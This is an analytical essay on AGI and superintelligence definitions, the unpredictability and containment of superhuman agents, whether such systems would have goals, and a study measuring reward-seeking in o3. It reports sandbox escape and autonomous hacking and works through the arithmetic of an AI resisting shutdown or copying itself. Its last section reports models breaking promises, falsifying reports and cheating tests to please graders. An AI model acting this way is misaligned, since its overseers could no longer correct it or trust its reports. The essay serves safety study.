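*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people more directly. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts psychologists' tests of human abilities to ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

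| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled from the first model to the second, but both models scored zero for storing new memories and 4 for retrieving knowledge, which partly measures whether a model avoids making up facts. No domain can score above 10, so the totals measure only how far a model falls short. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would earn the same 10 points for mathematics as one that had mastered school algebra and calculus. The totals also depend on the choice to weight all domains equally, and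 judging each model by its worst domain would give both models zero.

Engineers can partly compensate for the memory problem with software outside the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a system has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost, when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. AGI Society reports that Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. This suggests that it would beat GPT-5's score for reasoning about new problems.

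So part of the apparent gap in ability may be a lack of equipment, which engineers could fix quickly. But remembering the earlier steps of a game is much easier than learning a job over several months. The zero in the table is for that longer-term memory, and no ARC-AGI-3 score shows whether Astra has it.

### How the definitions apply

These systems do not meet any definition of superintelligence that has a clear threshold. Good's definition rules them out for a single weakness. Bostrom's allows a few, but these systems are weak at operating ordinary software and learning from experience, which are too important to count as minor exceptions to "virtually all domains of interest".

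The first part of Yudkowsky's first claim, a large lead in "many" domains, may not be far off, since AI is already strongly superhuman in several games and perhaps in parts of mathematics. The second part, efficiency in every domain, is much further away because people can still predict some of AI's mistakes. For example, someone who knows that a model tends to make up facts can predict that its confident answers about obscure subjects will often be wrong.

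Current systems don't reach the top level defined by Morris and colleagues. They may reach the much lower "Competent" level, which Genewein and colleagues treat as AGI. OpenAI's October results suggest AI might beat large groups of experts in some branches of mathematics, but the DeepMind standard for superintelligence requires AI to do this in virtually every domain.

The systems also fail the "human obsolescence" test, because human help still makes a difference. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. The Legg-Hutter measure has no threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether the systems qualify as superintelligent.

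Even this comparison overstates what any one system can do, because it combines the strengths of several. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. A company could connect several models so that each did what it was best at, but any weakness they all shared would remain.

One mistake should not count too heavily against a system, except under the strictest definitions of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. They also endorse a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with great strengths and serious deficits "savant" systems. She argues that AI may never go through a roughly humanlike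 stage, so people who wait for one as a sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

### Claims that AI has already arrived

Much of the public disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote that AGI was here because "generality has been achieved". He argued that earlier AI systems each had one purpose, while language models opened up a vast range of tasks. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, similarly dates AGI to the arrival of language models. Like Yudkowsky, he separates generality from performance, so in his view an early language model could be general without being very good.

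After the release of Astra, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither statement gave a definition or a test.

The people who denied it had different requirements in mind. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3 said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said the test measures only one part of human intelligence and that there may never be a single test for AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. His standard is learning efficiency, so a system could outperform every human and still fail it.

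Another early researcher, Ben Goertzel, said that Astra only did things he could have done himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is weak, because a machine that could do everything one expert can do would exceed most definitions of AGI.

Claims about superintelligence are bolder and often vaguer. In July, Sam Altman claimed that the AI singularity had arrived, days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). "Singularity" usually refers to the pace of change rather than a level of ability, so one could accept his claim and still deny that any superintelligence exists. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was already here, as the Israeli news site Walla reported in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה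 כבר כאן* ("Superintelligence Is Already Here").

Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote only that superintelligence "is arriving". Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, explains the word as "AI with intellect beyond human capability", which doesn't specify how many domains count. By that definition, it is hard to say why a chess engine isn't already superintelligent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes Wang's view that the remaining obstacles are "no longer intelligence" but domain-specific know-how, practical "plumbing" and experimentation. Under most of the definitions, however, a system needs know-how to outperform people. Wang's obstacles therefore seem more like the last bottlenecks before the threshold than a reason to think AI has crossed it.

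The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to people who dismiss each achievement once AI has made it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened. His complaint is fair, because anyone who names a test in advance should change their mind when AI passes it. But his colleagues would have seen these events as warnings of what might come next, which may not have arrived yet.

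Yudkowsky treats the Riemann proof in the same way. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. He compares the result to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent, when weapons need about 90 per cent. The material isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI.

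## Why a superhuman agent's strategies are hard to foresee

The forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 misjudged what AI could achieve. Predicting how a more capable system will achieve something is usually harder, because anyone who could predict each of its steps could copy them and do as well.

### Vinge's principle

The argument is named after Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to invent the character's ideas, so the author would have to be as clever as the character.

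Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A person who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its every move without a machine's help.

Failing to predict a chess opponent's moves doesn't show that the opponent is more skilled. A player as strong as Deep Blue might often guess its moves wrong, because many positions have several good moves. A program that moves at random is also hard to predict, even though it plays badly.

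Researchers have since built players that work by prediction. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that learned to predict how the engine Stockfish would evaluate each legal move. It reached grandmaster level in fast games against people without searching ahead. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's most accurate version chose Stockfish's move 63.5 per cent of the time. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares weaker networks. One of them agreed with Stockfish 19 percentage points more often than another and was 653 rating points stronger, enough to score about 98 per cent against it. More agreement did not always mean stronger play, since a network that agreed on 29 per cent of moves was weaker than one that agreed on 27 per cent.

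These networks show that moves can be partly predicted, but not far ahead. If each guess is independently right 63.5 per cent of the time, the chance of guessing ten moves in a row is about 1 per cent. The predictor is also a machine, so its accuracy doesn't show that an unaided person could do the same.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People may be able to predict the outcome of an agent's actions even when they can't predict the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently expects to arrive. He only needs to know that his friend wants to reach the airport and knows the way, not where the trip starts.

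One commenter saw nothing strange in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat switches it on whenever the room gets too cold. Another pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole, even though gravity isn't intelligent.

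Arbital's thought experiment about a program called RandomBlue shows how a skilled agent's unpredictability differs from randomness. Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The onlooker's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but the onlooker should expect very different results. If serious blunders have a total probability of 2 per cent in each position, RandomBlue has a 55 per cent chance of making at least one in 40 moves. A move that seemed unlikely may be stronger than it looks if Deep Blue plays it, but is probably a mistake if RandomBlue does.

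An onlooker can work out where the pinball will end up from the probabilities of the individual bounces alone. To predict how Deep Blue's game will end, the onlooker also has to know that the program chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

Evidence of that ability has to come from somewhere. A reader's comment under Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov won their 1996 match by 4–2, and *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue. Its victory was therefore not a safe prediction. Today's engines have much longer records. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine. The standard formula turns a rating difference $d$ into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

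$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Stockfish should score about 77 per cent against an engine rated 208 Elo points lower. Someone who couldn't explain a single move by either engine could make this prediction from their ratings. A new kind of system has no record of past results to base a prediction on, and people may also be wrong about what it is trying to do.

### Weak and strong uncontainability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when humans cannot survey all the strategies it might use. According to *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), this depends on the domain and on who is surveying. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine every move it might play. The novice can easily contain it in the wider world, because it won't act outside the game, for example by knocking over the board.

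In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature changes with pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

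Strong uncontainability can come from a difference in knowledge alone, since the people who invented air conditioning had the same kind of brain as people in the eleventh century. Someone from the eleventh century who learned the physics would recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a good plan. Strong uncontainability leaves open whether a superintelligence could have strategies that nobody could explain to humans even afterwards, as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

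An agent can surprise people without being better than them, by searching a part of a domain that they find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be understood this way. For example, human amateurs could beat the program that found KataGo's weakness.

### Does superhuman performance imply uncontainability?

Arbital maintains that superhuman performance in a rich domain, where solutions better than the human ones are within reach, "strongly implies" cognitive uncontainability. The argument has four steps:

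1. A superhuman agent in a rich domain gets better results than any human.
2. A person who could predict all its choices could get equally good results by copying them.
3. So nobody can predict all its choices.
4. If people can't predict its choices, they can't survey its strategies.

The first step is true by definition, but it leaves open why the agent does better. Arbital gives the example of arithmetic, where a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. The computer needs no method that people have overlooked. An agent whose only advantage is speed could be strongly superhuman without any unfamiliar strategies.

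The second step works when choosing the action is the only hard part, as in chess, where anyone can move the pieces. But a spectator who correctly predicts a tennis champion's next shot still can't play it. Similarly, a security team might foresee that an AI will try every known software flaw on 100,000 computers within an hour, but be unable to do this itself.

A comment under Arbital's article on Vinge's principle raises the possibility of predicting Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations by hand, but nobody could finish them during a game. The principle must therefore be about predictions that people can make in time and without a comparable machine. Developers can run a copy of an AI to see what it does, but they learn only about the situations they test, and the AI may later be used in others.

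*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the third step as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting *every* decision. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance. A person might correctly predict many routine decisions.

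The fourth step has a gap, because being able to list an agent's options is not enough to predict its choice. A passenger with a map can list every route to the airport and still not know which one the driver will take. A chess novice can list the 20 or so legal moves in a position but can't examine what they lead to. With 20 choices a turn, one player has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten moves, not counting the opponent's replies.

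A more direct argument avoids the gap by leaving out prediction. If people could examine every available strategy and judge each one correctly, they would already have found the agent's better solution. So if the agent's advantage comes from its choice of strategy, people must have missed or misjudged at least one strategy. This supports the weak form of uncontainability.

The strong form needs separate evidence, because an agent can far outperform people even in a domain whose rules they know completely. A grandmaster who misses the point of an engine's move knows the rules of chess but hasn't calculated far enough. *Strong uncontainability* gives two reasons to expect the strong form in other domains. First, some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and newly discovered ways to exploit them have often surprised people. Second, history gives little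 reason to think that ours is the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe.

The historical argument is stronger for cells, minds and economies than for basic physics, which scientists have tested far more thoroughly than anyone had in the tenth century. People may know the laws underlying cells, minds and economies and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

### Domains that people can survey

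Some domains, such as noughts and crosses, are small enough for people to examine every possible move. Yudkowsky points out that this is true only while a program playing the game is confined to it. If the program could reach the internet by using its circuits as a radio transmitter, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

Containing a program therefore depends on what it can affect as well as on its task. *Strong uncontainability* asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that a sandbox contains an AI with no rich channel to the outside. It gives 20 and 80 per cent as possible answers without choosing between them. An agent's escape from OpenAI's training sandbox in 2026 is a reason for caution about the higher figure, though that sandbox may have been much less strict than the hypothetical one.

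People can sometimes limit an outcome without predicting the choices that lead to it, so Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will make completely safe AI impossible forever. An engineer who fits a mechanical brake to a lift can know the lift's maximum speed without knowing what its software will do. Finding a similar limit for a system that talks to people and writes software is much harder.

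### Solutions that people can check

People may be able to check a solution they could never have foreseen. The first version of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day without having to understand why it worked. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the statement already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files and found that the results rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

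The checking software can also have faults. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that bugs in the proof checker Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such faults. He still expected the Riemann proof to stand, because no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

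In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI systems became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. People responded by writing more independent checkers, since a false proof would have to pass all of them. Breitner also wrote one that is formally verified. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

A check also covers only the exact statement it is given. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can therefore be valid even if the written proof contains a mistake.

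Suppose an AI proposes a 40-year plan for a country's pensions, taxes and immigration. Nobody can run the country twice to compare the plan with an alternative. The plan's success depends on how families, companies and later governments react, and people may disagree about what would count as success. Reviewers can check the arithmetic, try parts of the plan in one region, and stop if early results differ from the forecast. These checks would not reliably reveal a serious problem that first appears in the thirtieth year.

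Unreliable checking is especially risky when good plans are rare. If the AI produces 1,000 plans, of which 10 are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones, they will approve 9 good plans and 99 bad ones. An approved plan then has only about an 8 per cent chance of being good. A proof checker that wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would almost never cause this problem. The reviewers would do even worse if the AI had chosen its plans by how convincing they looked.

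The eleventh-century householder could not judge the air conditioner from a sketch, but if someone built one and supplied the electricity, the householder could feel the room get cooler. Checking can make up for a lack of foresight when a test is quick, reliable and safe to run. These reviewers are in a worse position because the only complete test of the pension plan is to carry it out.

### What this means for forecasts

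If people can't survey an agent's strategies, they can't be confident it will fail just because they see no way for it to succeed, so they can't confidently set a low limit on what it could do. Aaronson took this view at a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement. When someone asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

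Some limits on what a superhuman agent could do rest on more than our failure to imagine a way around them. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, which we understand well enough to say that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This limit applies only to chemical methods, and physicists have made tiny amounts of gold in particle accelerators. The article also mentions a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel, based on the absence of visible aliens, which would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

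Yampolskiy quotes writers who rejected Vinge's idea that the future beyond superintelligence is unknowable. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Bostrom thought that economic reasoning could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, and that knowing their values would help predict what they would do with the world.

Uncontainability also doesn't show that an agent could do any particular thing. A person in the tenth century would have been wrong to rule out cooling a house by machine, but also wrong to assume that later generations' greater knowledge would let them make gold from lead in a crucible.

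On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might talk its way out of confinement, take over the stock market within a month starting from $1,000, or defeat the world's armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. If a person can't see how an AI would do these things, that is weak evidence that it couldn't. Showing that it could would require evidence about each feat, such as how easily people can be persuaded, how much money anyone can make from market prices in a month, or how quickly proteins can be turned into weapons.

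## Whether a general superintelligence would have goals and strategic awareness

Yudkowsky's second claim is that a general superintelligence would have every other advanced-agent property on his list. Most of those properties are abilities, and whether a system would use them, and for what, depends on its goals, if it has any. For example, an AI that could persuade people to release it from confinement might have no reason to try.

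### What the main properties require

Consequentialism is the property closest to having goals. Arbital describes it using the conditional probability $\mathbb{P}(Y \mid X)$, the chance of an outcome $Y$ if the system takes action $X$. A consequentialist looks for an action that makes the outcome likely. If it can search actions in many domains, a single plan can combine several domains. For example, an AI might use what it knows about chips, phones and networks to work out that it could imitate a mobile-phone signal by accessing its memory chips in a certain pattern, connect to the internet that way, and get more computing power there.

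A general superintelligence could follow such a chain, because people can. But consequentialism also concerns how a system chooses, and a system could reason about consequences without being disposed to act on that reasoning. For example, a program could explain the phone trick to anyone who asked but select its answers only for accuracy, regardless of their effects on the world.

Strategic awareness is easier to derive from efficiency, because people already have the relevant knowledge. A much weaker system could have it too. Arbital suggests that an AI might roughly grasp its situation before it understands phones or network security. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers a practical test, which is whether a system could say about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from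 turning it off. Unlike Yudkowsky, he also requires the system to use this knowledge in its own plans, so an assistant that answered both questions perfectly but made no plans would meet only Yudkowsky's definition.

Efficiency also implies a good understanding of human psychology. If people could predict how someone would react to a lie, an efficient system could predict it at least as well. Arbital warns that such a system could guess which results its operators hope to see and arrange for them to see those results. But a system may need to understand people for harmless reasons, such as translating a novel.

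Whether a general superintelligence has any incentive to manipulate people depends partly on how its developers score it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes advice optimised for its results from advice optimised for its results on the condition that the client takes a given action. For example, if developers score an AI investment adviser on its clients' profits, it can raise its score by frightening clients into following good advice. If they instead score it on how well it forecasts the profit from each option, frightening clients doesn't raise its score.

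Yudkowsky lists self-improvement separately from general intelligence because nobody knows whether a system needs to be general to improve itself. An efficient system could take any step in AI research that a person could think of, so it could help to build better AI. It wouldn't need to want to become more capable, just as a human AI researcher doesn't need to want a better brain. Drexler argues that self-transforming agents have no natural role in this process. In his account, AI tools speed up research and development, which in turn improves AI technology.

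The argument is weakest for pivotal material capabilities, because efficiency relative to humans doesn't guarantee feats that no human can perform. Arbital describes one possible route, in which an AI learns to predict protein structures, then designs proteins with chosen structures and uses them to build molecular-scale machines. A large lead in "many" domains wouldn't guarantee such a capability either, since molecular engineering might not be one of them. A narrow AI could also have a pivotal material capability and be poor at everything else.

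### The missing premise

The central inference in Yudkowsky's account concerns convergent instrumental strategies, which are strategies that agents with very different goals would find useful. Examples include staying in operation and gaining resources, such as money or computing power. According to Arbital, an AI that is efficient relative to human civilisation could use any tactic people can think of and see the logic of any convergent strategy they can see. If its designers hoped that it would find cooperation worthwhile, it could also find any strange alternative that a person could find.

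To get from there to a prediction about behaviour, the argument needs five steps:

1. People can see that staying in operation and gaining resources help to achieve most goals.
2. An efficient system sees every strategy that people can see.
3. A general superintelligence would therefore see that these strategies serve most goals.
4. It has a goal that these strategies would serve, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
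5. It will therefore adopt these strategies or better ones.

Efficiency is a reason to think the system would see the strategies, but concluding that it would adopt them also requires assuming that it has a suitable goal.

The definition of efficiency can hide the assumption that a superintelligence has goals, because it measures strategies against *the agent's own* preferences. On this reading, a general superintelligence has goals by definition. On a weaker reading, efficiency means only that people can't improve on the strategies the system recommends for goals they give it, which doesn't imply that it has goals of its own. Both readings are coherent, but an argument is invalid if it uses the weaker one to conclude that superintelligence is achievable and the stronger one to conclude that it would resist being switched off.

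If a system does choose its actions for the sake of some outcome, simple arithmetic shows why staying in operation is so widely useful. Let $a$ be the chance of the outcome if the system keeps running and $b$ the chance if people switch it off. An attempt to prevent the shutdown works with probability $s$. If a failed attempt costs nothing, the chance of the outcome after an attempt is

$$s a + (1-s) b$$

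which is greater than $b$ whenever $a > b$ and $s > 0$. The calculation doesn't depend on what the outcome is. Suppose a research AI has a 90 per cent chance of curing a disease if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if people switch it off, since others might finish the work. An attempt that works half the time raises the chance of a cure from 10 to 50 per cent.

The result changes if people would respond to a failed attempt by abandoning the research, because the chance of achieving the goal after an attempt is then only $sa$. An attempt that works half the time still gives a 45 per cent chance, but one that works a tenth of the time gives 9 per cent, which is worse than accepting the shutdown. A weak system can therefore have a reason to comply even when a strong one with the same goal has a reason to resist.

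Some goals give a system no such reason. A system that has to answer one question in the next second gains nothing by surviving longer than that. If a system's only goal is for somebody to finish a job, it has no reason to resist an equally good replacement, because $a$ and $b$ are then the same. A system might also have the goal of letting its operators switch it off.

It is hard to get the same result by forbidding particular strategies. According to Arbital, when one strategy is blocked, an increasingly powerful consequentialist will tend to use the most similar strategy that is still available. For example, if engineers forbid an AI from disabling its off-switch but leave its goal unchanged, it might copy itself to another computer.

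### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Drexler disputes the picture of superintelligence as a single mind with goals. He argues that researchers borrowed it from an idealised model of human decision-makers, although AI systems are often quite unlike minds. He proposes thinking of AI as a growing set of services, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One service develops new ones, so the set can eventually cover any task people want done. If farmers need a program to recognise a new crop disease, for example, the development service builds one.

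In this model, the whole system that develops and provides services has general ability, but no single program needs to have it. Agents can be among the products, but they don't drive progress. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. It could draw on vast knowledge of the world, including knowledge of computers and off-switches, and still only translate.

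Drexler also argues that high intelligence doesn't imply broad ambitions. Economists often call an agent rational if its preferences are consistent in certain ways. A translation program that always prefers a better translation to a worse one can meet this standard while having no preferences about anything else, however much reasoning it uses. Drexler accepts that resources and survival would be useful for a wide range of goals, but he argues that this isn't true of all goals and that systems with bounded goals could provide comprehensive services.

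Yudkowsky allows for something similar with his "advanced nonagent", a powerful program that never runs an agent's loop. Arbital has very little about such programs, but the concept shows that Yudkowsky doesn't think cognitive power logically entails agency.

To be a general superintelligence, a set of services would have to be efficient in every domain, and that includes making plans that combine engineering, law and psychology. Separate specialists could miss an opportunity that anyone who knew a little about all three would notice, so some service would have to combine their knowledge. It could do so by writing plans on request. Carlsmith stresses that a system that merely generates plans isn't necessarily planning as an agent, because it may not be choosing its output to promote any objective of its own.

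Arbital notes that a system that isn't an agent as a whole can still contain something like an agent, a process that chooses actions for their results. Strong optimisation of sufficiently flexible parts could produce such a process without anyone intending it. For example, natural selection had no foresight, but by optimising DNA for reproduction it eventually produced humans, who plan ahead.

Drexler argues nearly the opposite, that strong optimisation for a bounded task can limit a system's capabilities. The two views apply to different kinds of training. If developers judge a translation program one sentence at a time, the ability to plan a year ahead would not improve its results, so optimisation might remove that ability. The same ability could be very useful in a system that has to run a business for a year. Natural selection acted on the outcomes of animals' whole lives in a complicated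 world, so it is a better guide to the second system than to the first.

Drexler expects AI services to bring many risks, including by helping people who want to build dangerous agents, and he says researchers need to study how to avoid unintended agent-like behaviour. But he expects strongly self-modifying agents to appear, if at all, in a world that already has superintelligent services to help manage them.

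### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith avoids the question of what counts as superintelligence by naming the properties that would make an AI dangerous if it sought power over people:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
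- **Strategic awareness.** The models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

A system can meet all three conditions without being superhuman in every domain, or efficient in any. Agentic planning doesn't require a single fixed goal, ambitions that last for years, or the ability to act without being asked. A program that only answers questions can qualify if it plans to achieve an objective. Thermostats and forest fires don't qualify because they don't plan with a model of the world, even though they reliably produce certain results.

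The conditions come apart in familiar systems:

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No, since winning at Go brings little power | Yes, within the game | No, since it models only the board |
| A text model that writes an excellent business plan on request | Possibly | Not if it merely generates the plan | No, unless it uses such knowledge in plans of its own |
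| A group of programs that together replace a chief executive | Yes, if it outperforms the best executives | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group |
| A general superintelligence, if efficiency covers only its answers | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Carlsmith tests the services model with an example of a group of programs. One program generates business plans, and another predicts how much each would earn. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other programs. No single program plans how to make the company money in an acceptable way, but the group as a whole does. A world of bounded services could therefore contain powerful agents, depending on how people connect the services.

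### Whether competition favours agents

Even if superintelligence doesn't require agents, companies may build them anyway, and Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect this. First, agents are useful, because goals such as selling a product or running an experiment seem to require choosing actions for their results in new situations. He puts most weight on this reason. Second, the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one system that plans and understands the world, then adapt it to each task. He compares this to a market for wooden tables. Customers might be just as happy with tables that don't burn, but they will get flammable ones if wood is the cheapest material. Third, planning may emerge as a by-product of training a sophisticated system for something else.

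Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says people want results and see advice as a poor substitute. An investor would rather have the money than a recommendation to buy a share in the next few microseconds, and a traveller would rather arrive than get good directions.

Drexler replies that agents with general intelligence "offer no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Carlsmith himself lists several reasons for doubt. Many tasks don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, specialised systems are often more efficient, and the risks of agents may put buyers off. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with a much narrower understanding of what was going on around them than someone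 might have expected them to need.

The time that human supervision takes is one source of pressure towards agents. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps of ten seconds each, and a person needs two minutes to approve a step. The AI alone finishes in under three hours, but approving every step adds 33 hours. A company would find it hard to keep requiring these approvals if its competitors skipped them. If a person only has to approve 20 important steps, though, supervision adds just 40 minutes. This fits Drexler's view that people can guide and monitor fast AI development without being part of every cycle. Selective approval works only if people can tell in advance which steps are important.

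So far, both sides have been partly right. Companies now sell assistants that carry out long tasks, which supports the argument that agents are useful. But human researchers still set the agenda for AI in science, so people have been slower to hand over strategic decisions than routine ones. Competition can explain why companies build systems that plan towards the goals people give them, but whether those systems will have other goals depends on how training shapes them.

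### Models that try to please their grader

The best recent evidence about unintended goals comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which one the model has learned by watching what it does.

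*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model seeks reward by changing what it believes. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy read the reverse. If the model seeks the grader's reward, each copy should switch to the style it read that the grader rewards.

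The documents had to describe the other authorities as well as the grader, and give them conflicting preferences. In early trials, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too. A model that wanted to please users might then copy the grader's taste for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues also avoided just stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

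They first checked the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model already favoured the grader, so this training may have been too weak to reverse the preference.

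They then applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's model o3, using a run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later stages sided with the grader more strongly. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The model's responses to conflicts between users, leadership and European Union law changed little, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

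Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a case where honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
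|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading the documents, so that figure doesn't show that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 per cent is the surprising figure, because it shows that the model could easily keep its word when it believed the grader wanted it to. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, gave a similar result.

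Models that had learned to cheat on tests also followed the grader's supposed preferences more. In one open model, training in which it learned to cheat increased the average effect of these preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 points.

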